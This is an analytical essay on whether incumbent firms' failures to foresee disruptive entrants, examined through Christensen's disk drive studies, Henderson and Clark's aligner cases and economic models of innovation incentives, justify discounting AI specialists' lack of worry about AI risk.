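# Outsider Startups, Incumbent Firms, and Whether Domain Experts Are Slow to See New Risks

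## The claim and the questions it contains

Established companies often lose their markets to newcomers. A popular explanation is that long success in one business taught their managers what to pay attention to, so they missed newcomers who did something else. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply the same idea to individual people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on the dangers of AI, says that the Uber drivers he asks about self-driving cars either are not worried or have no idea what he is talking about, and that accountants give him "blank stares" when he asks whether blockchain threatens them. He was making a point about AI experts, in reply to a chart that the essayist Brian Tomasik had put on the website Reducing Suffering. In the chart, people with long careers in commercial software tended to expect AI to outgrow human abilities gradually. Yampolskiy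 answered that being too close to something can make it hard to see the big picture.

Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

1. Incumbents, meaning firms already established in a market, fail to foresee the entrants, or new firms, that overtake them.
2. Their deep knowledge of the old business is the cause.
3. AI specialists, meaning people whose expertise is in building or studying AI systems, stand to the dangers of AI as incumbents stand to entrants.
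4. So when AI specialists are not worried, their lack of worry is weak evidence that AI is safe.

Even if all four steps hold, the argument only removes a reason for reassurance. An expert's calm is evidence of safety only to the extent that the expert would have been less calm had there been a danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten specialists would be calm if AI were safe and three in ten if it were dangerous. Meeting one calm specialist then multiplies the odds of safety by 9/3, or three. If expertise blinds people, so that eight in ten would be calm even if AI were dangerous, the same meeting multiplies the odds by only 9/8. Calm would be evidence of danger only if specialists were more likely to be calm when AI is dangerous than when it is safe, and nothing in the four steps suggests that. Anyone who wants to show that AI is dangerous has to do it on other grounds.

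### Firms, people and two kinds of innovation

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market when a new technology or rival appears, and an entrant is a firm new to that market. An insider is a person whose main experience is inside the field in question, and an outsider is a person whose main experience is outside it. Stories about startups and large firms tend to confuse the two distinctions. Engineers who quit an incumbent to start a competing company have founded an entrant, but they are insiders who know the old industry as well as anyone. When a startup staffed by insiders beats an incumbent, that doesn't show that outsiders outperform experts.

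Domain expertise is deep knowledge gained through long work in one field or industry. A new risk may come from outside that field. Yampolskiy's driver knows driving, but the threat to the driver's job comes from robotics, which the driver may know nothing about. An AI specialist, by contrast, has expertise in the technology whose dangers are in dispute.

The distinction between sustaining and disruptive innovation comes from Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School. A sustaining innovation improves a product in ways that existing customers already value. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) gives the example of the fifth blade in a razor. A disruptive innovation is at first worse by the main customers' standards. It starts among customers whom incumbents neglect and improves until it takes the main market. Xerox, for instance, sold photocopiers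 to large corporations at high prices, while school librarians and bowling-league organizers made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s, new firms introduced personal copiers that small customers could afford, then gradually built a major position in Xerox's main market.

The copier makers began in what Christensen calls a new market, selling to people who had not been buying at all. Other disruptive entrants begin at the low end of an existing market, with customers for whom the incumbent's product is better and more expensive than they need. Whether an innovation is disruptive also depends on the firm. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) point out in *Disruptive Innovation* that the internet was a sustaining innovation for mail-order retailers, who could use it to do more of what they already did, but a disruptive one for shops.

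The definition of disruption does not require success. Christensen and colleagues note that many internet retailers set out on a disruptive path in the late 1990s, but only a small number prospered. They also advise established firms that small competitors at the edges of their business are very likely not worth a response, unless they are on a disruptive path. This matters for the first step of the inference because an incumbent that dismisses a newcomer will often be right, and correct dismissals make less interesting stories.

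### How "disruption" came to mean any upset

The idea that new firms bring about economic change is older than Christensen. The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in 1911 that stagecoach owners generally do not build railways. He named the process "creative destruction" in a 1942 book. In the chapter on it, *Creative Destruction*, Schumpeter (1950) argued that the most important competition comes from new goods, technologies and kinds of organization, and that it threatens the existence of established firms, while ordinary price competition only reduces their profits. For example, a neighborhood shop has less to fear from a similar shop than from department stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets.

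Schumpeter, however, thought incumbents could see this competition coming, so the claim that they fail to see it must have another source. He wrote that it "disciplines before it attacks" because a businessman feels threatened by it even when he is alone in his field and government experts can find no competitor. He interpreted much of what looks like monopolistic scheming, such as cartels and rigid prices, as an effort to survive by firms that know their markets are changing.

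*Disruptive Technologies* (Bower and Christensen, 1995), the *Harvard Business Review* article that introduced the term, opens with a list of leading companies that failed to stay on top when technologies or markets changed. Goodyear and Firestone were late to radial tires, Xerox let Canon create the market for small copiers, and IBM, which dominated mainframe computers, was years late to the simpler minicomputer. Bower and Christensen attributed such failures to how managers choose investments rather than to an inability to see new technologies. Managers ask whether their customers want a new technology and whether it will be profitable, they argued, and the better managers are at asking, the more completely their investments follow the customers they already have.

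In the introduction to *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Christensen argued, paradoxically, that good management was the most powerful reason well-run firms such as Digital Equipment and IBM lost their lead (quoted in *The Technology Industry and Clayton Christensen’s Innovator’s Dilemma*). By 2003 he had changed "disruptive technologies" to "disruptive innovation", because a new way of doing business, rather than a new device, often upset an industry.

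Christensen set out to replace the explanations that prevailed in the 1990s. According to the 2018 history of the theory by Christensen and colleagues, these blamed the complexity of new technology, organizational inertia, and faulty thinking by managers. The second step of the inference, that knowledge of the old business causes the blindness, is a version of the faulty-thinking explanation, so people who cite Christensen in support of it are citing a theory he offered as an alternative.

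Christensen and colleagues judge that popular writers now apply "disruptive innovation" and "disruptive technology" to almost any threat or change. For their history, they searched publications from 1993 to 2016 for either term, singular or plural, and found 66,773 articles in general-interest outlets and 133 in academic management journals. By Christensen's definition, Uber did not disrupt taxis, although it is the standard example of a disruptive company. It started in San Francisco, which taxis already served well, and its customers were people who already hired rides, many of whom thought Uber's service was better. The taxi companies also noticed Uber. Christensen and colleagues describe them launching their own hailing apps and fighting parts of Uber's business as illegal.

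The main problem with using "disrupted" loosely is that it weakens the inference drawn from the cases. If every fallen incumbent counts as disrupted, a writer collects cases by looking for firms that fell. Even a long list of such cases doesn't show that incumbents usually fall, or that the ones that fell had failed to look for new risks.

### Not seeing, not acting, and who gets hurt

Sales figures can look the same whether a manager has never heard of a rival or has studied it and decided to spend the money elsewhere. Writers on disruption do not always separate the two cases. Christensen and colleagues write in a single sentence that incumbents tend to ignore entrants that create new markets or may not even detect them. Some of the evidence behind the theory points to a failure to act rather than a failure to notice. Christensen and Bower reported in 1996 that established firms led their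 industry in developing even radical technologies whenever existing customers had a use for them. The same firms let simpler technologies languish when the only buyers were in emerging markets, because money and effort went to projects for powerful customers. Since these firms could master the harder technologies, they probably understood the simpler ones.

In an intermediate case, a firm sees the rival but misjudges its path. When Netflix started in 1997, it sent films by post, which took days. That had little appeal for Blockbuster's customers, who mostly rented new releases on impulse. Christensen and colleagues say that Blockbuster's decision to ignore Netflix would not have been a blunder if Netflix had kept to film buffs and early owners of DVD players. But Blockbuster needed to foresee that streaming would later bring Netflix to Blockbuster's core customers, which is harder than noticing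 a competitor.

The argument about AI depends heavily on whether incumbents failed to see the risks or saw them and did not act. If they mostly failed to see them, their confident statements at the time were wrong, and one might distrust the confident statements of AI specialists by analogy. If they mostly saw the risks and did not act, an honest answer from their engineers would have been accurate. The lesson for AI would then be to believe what specialists say about danger and watch what their employers do about it, which is nearly the opposite.

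The incumbent's mistake also differs from the AI specialist's supposed mistake in who is harmed. A firm that misses a rival loses its own sales, so it has a strong financial reason to keep looking. A firm or profession that misses a danger in its own product may leave most of the harm to other people, and may earn more in the meantime by not looking very hard. Yampolskiy's drivers and accountants are like the firms that miss rivals, since the new technology threatens their own living. The dangers that worry AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it, would affect the whole public, including the specialists. So a record of incumbents missing competitors doesn't show that specialists miss dangers without some further argument, and it is not obvious whether the difference makes specialists more or less likely to miss them. Specialists may have more reason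 to ignore a danger than a threatened firm has to ignore a rival, but they also understand AI far better than a taxi driver understands a self-driving car.

The claim also leaves open whether the rigidity is in experts' thinking or in their firms' procedures. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark argued in 1990 that established firms build into their procedures what they know about how a product's parts fit together, and that a new arrangement of the parts makes that knowledge useless. People can follow an outdated procedure even though they know better. Christensen and colleagues recount that researchers who interviewed managers of disk-drive firms found a budgeting process that favored large, known markets even where senior managers had set out to pursue new ones. They also describe a newspaper that set up its online business as a separate organization from the start and, unlike its competitors,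 kept its lead in the move from print to digital. One newspaper is weak evidence, but reorganizing should not help much if the problem is how people think.

Specialists answer surveys about AI as individuals, without the budgeting processes that constrain firms. If rigidity comes mainly from how organizations work, the business cases give little reason to doubt a specialist's judgment, though they may give good reason to doubt that an AI company would change course on hearing it. If long experience makes individuals rigid, there is reason to doubt the specialist's judgment as well.

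### What could test each step

Company histories can show whether particular incumbents failed to foresee particular entrants, provided that they rest on records from the time, such as memos, budgets, prototypes and minutes. Managers' later recollections are weaker evidence because the outcome is already known. Even a large collection of histories cannot show how common the failure is. To measure that, researchers have to count cases across whole industries, including incumbents that survived and entrants that failed.

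It is harder to tell from business cases whether knowledge is the cause, because an incumbent has old customers and an old product whose sales a new one would reduce, as well as old knowledge. In an experiment, a psychologist can test the effect of knowledge separately by giving experts and novices the same problem, changing the rules halfway, and seeing who adapts. But a task small enough for a laboratory may have little to do with running a company or judging a technology, so studies of professionals at their ordinary work are needed as a check.

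Nobody can directly test the analogy between AI specialists and incumbent firms. The closest evidence comes from other fields where experts missed or caught dangers in their own work, because those cases involve harm rather than competition. The analogy also assumes that AI specialists are generally unworried, which surveys and public statements can check. If many are worried, there are fewer unworried specialists whose views need explaining.

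The most direct way to test how much weight specialists' opinions deserve is to compare the accuracy of their forecasts with that of generalists and outsiders. If specialists predict AI better than other people do, the claim that closeness to their field blinds them is doubtful, regardless of what happened to Blockbuster. Forecasters can score predictions about what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date once that date passes, but skill at those questions may not carry over to predicting a catastrophe that has never happened.

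## Theories of why established firms respond late

Economists and management scholars have several theories of why incumbents launch new kinds of products years after entrants do. Only some of them require that managers failed to foresee the change.

### When waiting pays

A company that already profits from an old product has less to gain from a new one than a newcomer does. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares a monopolist with an inventor who licenses an invention to a competitive industry. Suppose the invention cuts production costs so far that the old process can no longer compete. If the monopolist's profit rises from P to P′, it gains only P′ − P, while the inventor, who had no earlier profit to lose, collects all of P′ in royalties. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect, because part of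 the new profit only replaces the old. Managers call the same problem cannibalization, because the new product takes sales from the firm's old one.

Arrow's result also covers inventions too small to make the old process obsolete. If an invention lowers the unit cost from c to c′, competing firms will pay the inventor a royalty of up to c − c′ on every unit they sell. A monopolist saves the same amount per unit, but it gains less in total than the inventor could collect in royalties, because it restricts output to keep its price high and so sells fewer units.

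The monopolist's disadvantage is proportionally smaller for more valuable inventions. A firm already earning a profit of 10 would gain 990 from an invention worth 1,000, while a newcomer would gain 1,000. So the replacement effect is a poor explanation for why an incumbent would miss a very valuable invention.

A hypothetical example shows the effect. An incumbent earns 10 from its old product and would earn 16 from selling both that and a new one. If an entrant launches the new product instead, the entrant earns 7 and the incumbent's profit falls to 5. An incumbent that expects no rival gains 6 by launching the new product, which is less than the entrant's 7. If development costs 6.5, the entrant will launch and the incumbent won't, even if the incumbent's managers understand the new product perfectly.

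Arrow had assumed that only the monopolist could invent. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that the calculation changes when a rival is about to enter, because the incumbent can no longer count on earning 10. It will earn 16 if it moves first and 5 if it doesn't, a difference of 11. The entrant would earn only 7, so the incumbent would outbid it for a patent on the new product. Economists call this preemption. The incumbent has the stronger incentive whenever one owner of both products would earn more (here, 16) than two competing owners would earn together (5 + 7 = 12). Salop (2021), in *Potential Competition and Antitrust Analysis*, explains that this is usually true because competition pushes prices down, but that it can fail if the entrant has much lower costs or a better or very different product. He uses the same arithmetic to explain why a dominant firm will pay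 more than other buyers for a small competitor.

When an incumbent can preempt a rival, its decision to launch depends on p, the probability its managers assign to the rival entering if they do nothing. They expect to earn 10 − 5p by waiting, so launching gains them 6 + 5p before the development cost, assuming it keeps the rival out. With a development cost of 6.5, launching pays if p is above 0.1. In the example, the entrant would come in because its payoff of 7 exceeds that cost, so an incumbent that waits has misjudged its rival. The replacement effect explains why a secure monopolist is slow, but it doesn't justify waiting when managers are wrong to think they are secure.

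An incumbent can, however, be slow for several reasons even when its managers see the rival clearly. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the theory, lists the conditions behind his and Newbery's result on preemptive patenting. Among other things, the firm that spends the most must be almost certain to win the patent, the patent must block every other route into the market, and the winner must be unable to bargain with the loser over rights to the new technology. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed how much the last condition matters. If firms can sell patents to each other, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race, and one of the two firms then buys the other's patent. An incumbent that lets someone else do the research and negotiates later may therefore be making a sensible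 choice.

The economist Jennifer Reinganum dropped the assumption of certainty. In her 1983 model, spending more on research raises a firm's chance of a discovery at any given moment but never guarantees one. If the invention is drastic, meaning that its owner can set a price as if the old technology did not exist, the prize is the same for both firms. But the incumbent keeps collecting its old profit until somebody wins, so it has less reason to hurry. It therefore invests less than the challenger, and Reinganum (1984) concluded in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* that it wins the patent less than half the time. This doesn't hold for every invention. Gilbert notes that the incumbent can again preempt the entrant when the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, and that plausible numbers can make the incumbent invest at more than twice the entrant's rate.

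A leading firm may also slow down because of the research it has already done. In a model by Ulrich Doraszelski that Gilbert describes, a firm's chance of success depends on its accumulated research as well as its current spending. A firm that is ahead may then cut its spending and rely on what it already knows while the firm behind works harder, which would look like complacency from outside.

Arrow's argument was about cheaper ways of making the same product. New products are more complicated because a firm can sell the old and the new to different customers. In the example, if owning both products earned 18 instead of 16, the incumbent would gain 8 and have a stronger incentive than the entrant even with no threat of entry. *Product Innovation Incentives* models this case with customers who differ in which product suits them. It finds that a monopolist selling the old product has a stronger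 incentive to add the new one than a separate firm does if and only if the new product is of higher quality. A disruptive innovation, in Christensen's sense, starts out worse by the main customers' standards, so in that model the incumbent has the weaker incentive.

None of these models requires managers to be ignorant of the technology, and in all of them knowing more about it helps. Cannibalization seems to have a substantial effect in at least one industry. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) attributes at least 51 percent of incumbents' delay in hard disk drives to it.

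### Customers and budgets

Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the same industry and reached a different explanation. He collected the specifications of every disk drive model introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994 and found that established firms led in every sustaining innovation, even very hard ones such as thin-film recording heads, on which IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million. This disproved his initial suspicion that leading firms fell behind because technology changed too fast for them. They lost their lead because of a series of smaller drives, which engineers built mostly from off-the-shelf parts.

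In 1981 a typical 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes and a new 5.25-inch drive held 10, at four times the cost per megabyte. Minicomputer manufacturers, the main buyers of 8-inch drives, had no use for the smaller drive, but desktop manufacturers wanted it because it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000. Over the 1980s the capacity of new 5.25-inch drives grew about 50 percent a year, while the capacity that minicomputer users needed grew about 25 percent. At those rates, a capacity that starts at 10 megabytes catches up with a requirement that starts at 40 in about 7.6 years (10 × 1.5^t = 40 × 1.25^t). The entrants selling 5.25-inch drives then had a product that the incumbents' own customers would buy.

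Drawing partly on interviews with marketing and engineering executives, Christensen argued that the incumbents didn't build small drives earlier because they were "held captive by their customers". Inside each firm, projects to build small drives lost the competition for money and engineers that Christensen and Bower had described.

Seagate, the leading example of a late response, made 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers. In early 1985 its engineers built working 3.5-inch drives, and its marketing staff showed them to customers such as IBM. The customers wanted 40 to 60 megabytes for their next machines, but the prototypes held 20 and cost more per megabyte. The program manager lowered his sales forecast, and the executives canceled the program because work on 5.25-inch drives would bring in more revenue. Two years later a new company, Conner Peripherals, began selling 3.5-inch drives,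 mostly to Compaq for portable computers and small desktop models. By the time Seagate shipped its own in early 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth of 3.5-inch drives.

Seagate's engineers plainly saw the new drive, and Christensen writes that its executives read their own market very accurately. But the executives and their customers failed to foresee how large the market for portable computers would become. That failure is hard to blame on knowing too much about disk drives. Conner's founders were insiders too, since the company was a spinoff of Seagate and Miniscribe, another established drive maker. They knew much the same things as the people they left behind, but they had a different customer, which had also invested $30 million in Conner.

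The next change in drive size supports this reading. In 1989 the entrant Prairietek announced a 2.5-inch drive and took nearly all of a small new market. Conner, by then an established firm, followed in early 1990 and had 95 percent of the market by the end of the year. Its existing customers made laptops and wanted the smaller drive for notebook computers, so serving them gave Conner no reason to delay. Anyone who attributes late responses to experience would have to explain why Conner's experience did not slow it down.

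Christensen doubted that cannibalization was the main obstacle. A small drive sold for portable computers takes no sales from a large drive sold for desktops. But if fear of cannibalization makes a firm wait until small drives are good enough for desktops, the small drive it then launches to defend its old market will compete with its own large drives. Christensen's view conflicts with Igami's explanation of the same industry, although both could be true of different years.

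The theory of disruptive technology explains why incumbents fell better than why others survived. Danneels's *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* lists two open questions: why some incumbents succeed, and whether the theory can predict anything in advance. The theory also relies on interviews with people who already knew the outcome, though in Seagate's case the prototypes and the canceled program are harder to misremember than anyone's reasoning.

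### Skills that lose their value

An incumbent may want to adopt a new technology but lack staff who can do the work. In 1986 the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson distinguished "competence-enhancing" changes, which build on an industry's existing skills, from "competence-destroying" changes, which make the skills behind the old product useless for the new one. They studied the minicomputer, cement and airline industries and found that new firms tended to introduce the competence-destroying changes, while existing firms tended to introduce the competence-enhancing ones.

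In 1992, after studying twenty development projects in five companies, Dorothy Leonard-Barton argued that a company's core capabilities become core rigidities when a project needs something else. These capabilities include its employees' skills, its equipment, its ways of managing and rewarding people, and its opinions about which kinds of knowledge matter. If a company owes its success to one engineering discipline, for example, that discipline attracts the best recruits, and its engineers have the most say in design. A team whose project depends on a different discipline then has trouble getting good people or being heard.

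Neither theory requires managers to overlook the change. Competence-destroying change should be relatively easy to notice, because a firm will soon find out if its engineers lack the necessary skills. The old experts may be able to tell that the new product is coming even if they are bad at building it.

Disk drives are a difficult case for the theory that established firms respond late because a new technology destroys their competence. Christensen found that these firms led in sustaining innovations whether or not the technology was competence-destroying. They also had the skills to make smaller drives but lacked a reason to start. Two-thirds of the companies that made 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch model. The rest were about two years late, but their 8-inch drives performed as well as the entrants' drives.

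### Knowledge built into procedures

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) describes another industry, in which the incumbents started in good time and still failed. The industry made photolithographic aligners, the machines that project or print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The leading firm changed with each new generation of machine, even though the leader had nearly always invested heavily in the next generation. The components changed very little between generations, so it was strange that experienced firms could not keep up.

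Henderson and Clark base their explanation on the difference between component knowledge, which is about the parts of a product, and architectural knowledge, which is about how the parts fit and work together. They illustrate it with a company that makes large ceiling fans. A better blade is an incremental innovation because it leaves both kinds of knowledge useful. Central air conditioning is a radical innovation because it makes both obsolete. A portable fan is an architectural innovation. It has the same blade, motor and controls as a ceiling fan, but the motor sits close to the blade in a small housing, and the motor's weight and size affect everything else. The company's knowledge of the parts is still good, but some of its knowledge of how they connect is wrong.

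Architectural knowledge is hard to update because, after a while, nobody thinks about it. Early in an industry's history, engineers try many arrangements. Once manufacturers settle on a standard design, they stop, and their knowledge of the arrangement passes into routine:

- **Channels.** The company sets up a blade group and a motor group, and has them meet every week because those two parts affect each other most.
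- **Filters.** The people who design the controls learn that they need to know the motor's power but not what it is made of, so they ignore news about materials.
- **Strategies.** Engineers who want a quieter fan go straight to the motor and its housing, because that worked before.

These habits save time as long as the design stays the same. When the connections change, the groups keep meeting but may discuss the wrong things. A carmaker had this problem in the 1970s when it switched to a lighter steel. Its engineers designed a hood using methods that had always worked with the old steel, although no one knew quite why. In tests, the new hood shook with the engine's vibrations.

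Kasper Instruments is Henderson and Clark's most detailed case. In 1973 Kasper supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which press a patterned mask against the wafer. That year it introduced a machine that could also hold the mask a tiny distance away to avoid damage, which is called proximity printing. The mechanism that sets the gap is far more important in proximity printing, because it has to hold the mask and wafer exactly parallel at exactly the right distance during exposure, whereas in a contact aligner it only has to separate them while the operator lines them up. How well it holds them depends on how it works with the rest of the machine. Kasper modified its old mechanism slightly, and customers rarely used the new feature.

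When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper's staff blamed errors in the customers' processing, which had usually been the cause with contact aligners. When Canon brought out a proximity aligner with a redesigned mechanism, a team at Kasper examined it and called it "merely a copy" of their own. The team judged it by the criteria they had developed for contact aligners, under which the new mechanism was unimportant. Canon took 67 percent of all proximity aligner sales through 1986, and Kasper took 8 percent.

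Something similar happened to later leaders. Perkin-Elmer had 78 percent of sales in the next generation but only 10 percent in the one after that. Its engineers had correctly forecast the progress of each component, but they failed to see that better lenses and light-sensitive coatings would together give the rival technology a decisive advantage. GCA, which replaced Perkin-Elmer, at first dismissed Nikon's machine as a copy. Even after GCA's managers understood the threat, they could not match the machine, because they had organized their engineers by component and few of them were responsible for how the components worked together.

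This case supports the idea that knowledge causes blindness much better than anything in Christensen does. Experienced people had the rival product in front of them and misjudged it because they relied on what had been true of the old one. The blindness was narrow, however. Perkin-Elmer's engineers were right about every part, and Canon and Nikon did not win by knowing less about optics. An outsider who knew nothing about lenses would hardly have done better than Perkin-Elmer's engineers.

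Evidence from one industry also has limits. Henderson and Clark had costs and sales for every development project from 1962 to 1986, but they interviewed their more than one hundred participants in 1987 and 1988, when everyone knew which firms had succeeded. They sent their histories back to participants for correction and used internal records where they could. They also chose this industry partly because it contained several examples of what they were looking for, so their study shows that the mechanism exists but not how common it is. Kasper also had other problems, including difficulty with high-volume manufacturing and several rapid changes of top management.

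### What managers take for granted

C. K. Prahalad and Richard Bettis traced the problem to the beliefs of senior managers. In a 1986 article, they used the term "dominant logic" for the way managers picture their business and decide where its money should go. They argued that executives in diversified companies learn rules of thumb in the main business, then make poor decisions by applying them to businesses that work differently. The same thing can happen without diversification if a new technology changes the main business, because executives receive the relevant facts but judge them by rules that no longer hold.

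The dominant logic theory is the closest of these theories to the popular belief that success blinds people. It is also the easiest to misuse, because a writer can infer from any bad decision a dominant logic that would have produced it. Seagate's executives argued that a 3.5-inch drive could never cost less per megabyte than a 5.25-inch one. Their argument could reflect the dominant logic of people who had always competed on cost per megabyte, but their customers also cared about cost per megabyte. A newly hired executive with no experience of disk drives might have made the same decision after seeing the customers' replies. To show that beliefs were responsible, a researcher needs evidence of those beliefs that is independent of the decision, such as managers rejecting a product that their own customers were asking for.

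Dominant logic describes a management team, whose members can come to share a view through persuasion or promotion. Psychologists have a separate hypothesis, called cognitive entrenchment, that long experience makes an individual expert's thinking rigid. Testing it requires experiments on individuals. Henderson and Clark draw only an analogy between organizations that cling to old architectural knowledge and people who cling to disproved beliefs.

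### Telling the theories apart

The same failure can often support more than one theory. In the mid-1950s, engineers at RCA built a prototype portable transistor radio, but the company saw little reason to pursue what looked like an inferior product. Sony entered the American market with such radios, using technology licensed from RCA. Henderson and Clark present the radio as an architectural innovation. Christensen's account fits at least as well, since RCA knew how to build the radio but did not think it worth selling.

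Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, warned that researchers who test incentives alone will get spurious or noisy results if organizational problems also matter. An incumbent could spend little on a new technology because its incentive is weak, and could succeed rarely because it uses what it spends poorly. A researcher who counts only new products can't tell which of these explains a low count.

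The most useful evidence of why an incumbent responded late is what it did before the entrant succeeded. A working prototype that executives refused to fund suggests that incentives or customers held the firm back. An early product that performed badly suggests missing skills or outdated architectural knowledge. A written evaluation that dismisses the rival's product for the wrong reasons suggests a problem with architectural knowledge or dominant logic.

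| Theory | Do managers see the change? | What does the incumbent do? | What is insiders' expertise worth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement effect | Yes | Waits, because the new profit partly replaces the old | Fully useful |
| Preemption | Yes, including the rival | Moves first, unless managers underestimate the rival or the model's conditions fail | Fully useful |
| Customers and budgets | They see the technology but often not its future market | Develops it, then starves it of money | Good on the technology, weak on customers who don't exist yet |
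| Competence-destroying change, core rigidities | Usually | Tries, and does it badly or slowly | Poor for building the new product, possibly good for recognizing it |
| Architectural knowledge | They see the parts but not how the connections have changed | Invests early in an inferior product | Good on components, misleading on how they interact |
| Dominant logic | They see the facts but misread them | Dismisses the change or treats it as familiar | Misleading when the rules of the business change |

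## Company histories: what the insiders knew and when

At Seagate, Polaroid, Kodak and Google, employees had a working version of the new product about three years or more before the company sold one, although articles often say newcomers took these companies by surprise. Their managers' mistakes were mostly about who would buy the product, how soon, and whether it could ever be as profitable as the old one.

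### Disk drives

Entrants to the disk drive industry brought out a smaller drive four times between 1978 and 1989, so the industry offers several cases of the same kind of change. Christensen recorded who bought each drive and what the established firms did.

| New drive | First sellers and capacity | What the incumbents' customers wanted | First buyers | Response of established firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
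| 8-inch | Shugart Associates, Micropolis, Priam and Quantum, 1978–80; 10 to 40 megabytes | Mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400 megabytes | Minicomputer makers | One-third followed, about two years late |
| 5.25-inch | Seagate, 1980; 5 and 10 megabytes | Minicomputer makers wanted 40 to 60 megabytes | Desktop computer makers | Half had followed by 1985, on average two years late |
| 3.5-inch | Rodime, 1984, then Conner, 1987; about 20 megabytes in 1985 | Desktop makers wanted 40 to 60 megabytes | Makers of portable computers | 35 percent had followed by 1988 |
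| 2.5-inch | Prairietek, 1989 | Makers of portable computers wanted smaller, lighter drives | The same customers | Conner followed in early 1990, the others by late 1991 |

The customers had good reasons for rejecting the small drives. In 1981 a 5.25-inch drive had low capacity and a high cost per megabyte, and it took 160 milliseconds to find a piece of data, compared with 30 for an 8-inch drive. Mainframe manufacturers told the makers of 14-inch drives that they did not want an 8-inch one. But the capacity mainframe manufacturers needed grew only 15 percent a year, while the capacity of 8-inch drives grew more than 40 percent. By the mid-1980s 8-inch drives were good enough for the cheaper mainframes, and by Christensen's account every maker of 14-inch drives eventually left the industry.

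The entrants had little more foresight than the incumbents. In 1980 it was far from clear that many people would ever use a hard drive in a desktop computer, or could afford one. Seagate and the other early makers of 5.25-inch drives found that market by trial and error, selling to anyone who would buy. Incumbents with plenty of orders had no need to search for a market this way.

By 1985 Seagate was itself an incumbent, and its executives canceled its 3.5-inch drive that year. The company later revived the drive but sold it mainly to its old customers, the desktop manufacturers. As late as 1991, manufacturers of portable computers bought almost none of Seagate's 3.5-inch drives. Seagate shipped many of the drives with frames so that they would fit in the space for a 5.25-inch drive.

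Christensen (1993), in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, also tested whether experience had kept the incumbents' engineers designing drives in an obsolete way. If it had, entrants should have gotten more performance out of the same components. Some firms were consistently better at this than others, but Christensen found no statistically significant difference between entrants and established firms. The test could have missed a small difference, and it didn't cover the executives who decided which drives to sell. Still, it is the most direct evidence in these histories on whether expertise makes designers rigid, and it doesn't support the idea.

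### Lepore's challenge

In June 2014 Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, attacked Christensen's theory in a *New Yorker* article called "The Disruption Machine". She reexamined his main examples and argued that several of the supposed victims had done rather well. Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds* quotes her figures for Seagate. Its sales doubled between 1989 and 1990, to $2.4 billion. In 1997, when Christensen's book came out, it was the largest company in the industry, with revenues of $9 billion. Most of the entrants he had presented as successful disrupters later disappeared.

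These figures are compatible with Christensen's 1993 account. He reported that Seagate's revenues had begun to stagnate by 1988, because 3.5-inch drives were taking its desktop sales, and that it saved itself in 1989 by buying the disk drive business of Control Data, an older computer company. The purchase brought in about $1 billion in revenue, which probably explains most of the doubling. By 1993 Conner and Quantum had pushed Seagate into a weak third place in drives for personal computers. So Seagate did lose its original market to the smaller drive, though Lepore is right that this did not destroy the company. The chapter of the 1997 book that describes Seagate's canceled program omits the purchase, so a reader could easily think that Seagate had collapsed.

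Lepore also called Christensen's definition of success arbitrary. He counted a firm as successful if its revenue reached $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any year from 1977 to 1989, whatever happened to it afterward. Michael Raynor, who had written a book with Christensen, defended the definition in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*. He argued that any cutoff is arbitrary because every company eventually fails, and that Lepore had not shown that a different one would change the findings. His reply is fair if the question is who managed to launch a new kind of drive, but weaker if the question is whether incumbents do worse than entrants in the long run, because an entrant that flourished for a year and then went bankrupt counts as a success.

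In Christensen's data on the disk drive industry, few incumbents or entrants lasted. Of the 17 firms that made disk drives in 1976, 16 (94 percent) had failed or sold their drive businesses by 1995, leaving only IBM. Another 129 firms entered during those years, and 109 of them (84 percent) failed, though many of the entrants had less time in which to fail.

Some classifications are also open to argument. Quantum was among the most successful makers of 8-inch drives but missed the 5.25-inch generation almost completely. In 1986 and 1987, as its revenue disappeared, it merged with a partly owned subsidiary that made 3.5-inch drives, and the subsidiary's executives took over. Christensen treats the result as essentially a new company, but someone else could reasonably call it an incumbent that survived by backing a small team outside its main business.

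The 1.8-inch drive, the newest disruptive format in Christensen's 1997 book, never displaced the larger ones. The dispute also went beyond disk drives. Lepore pointed out that U.S. Steel, supposedly disrupted by small mills that melted scrap, was still the largest American steel producer. Raynor replied that Nucor, the leading small-mill company, had grown much faster. In 1966 U.S. Steel had revenue of $4.4 billion and Nucor had $21 million, but by 2012 each had a little over $19 billion. Lepore also noted that Christensen had predicted in 2007 that the iPhone would fail. Christensen told *Bloomberg Businessweek* that he had mistaken it for a sustaining innovation competing with Nokia's phones, when it was a disruptive one competing with laptops. That may be correct, but it is hard to prove a theory wrong if analysts can reclassify a product after it succeeds.

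In the same interview, which WGBH (2020) quotes, Christensen accused Lepore of breaking "all of the rules of scholarship", but Electronic Design notes that he did not discuss disk drives. Slate (2014) judged that her cherry-picked counterexamples could not overthrow the theory, just as his cherry-picked examples could not prove it. The charge of cherry-picking is too harsh for his disk drive data, which he describes in Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation* as a census of the industry rather than a sample. However, he chose the industry because a friend had advised him to study companies that live and die as quickly as fruit flies. It was unusually turbulent, so even a complete record of it can't show how often incumbents fall in ordinary industries.

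Lepore and Christensen's defenders disagree mainly about how companies fared afterward. Their disagreement doesn't change the evidence on what Seagate's engineers knew in 1985.

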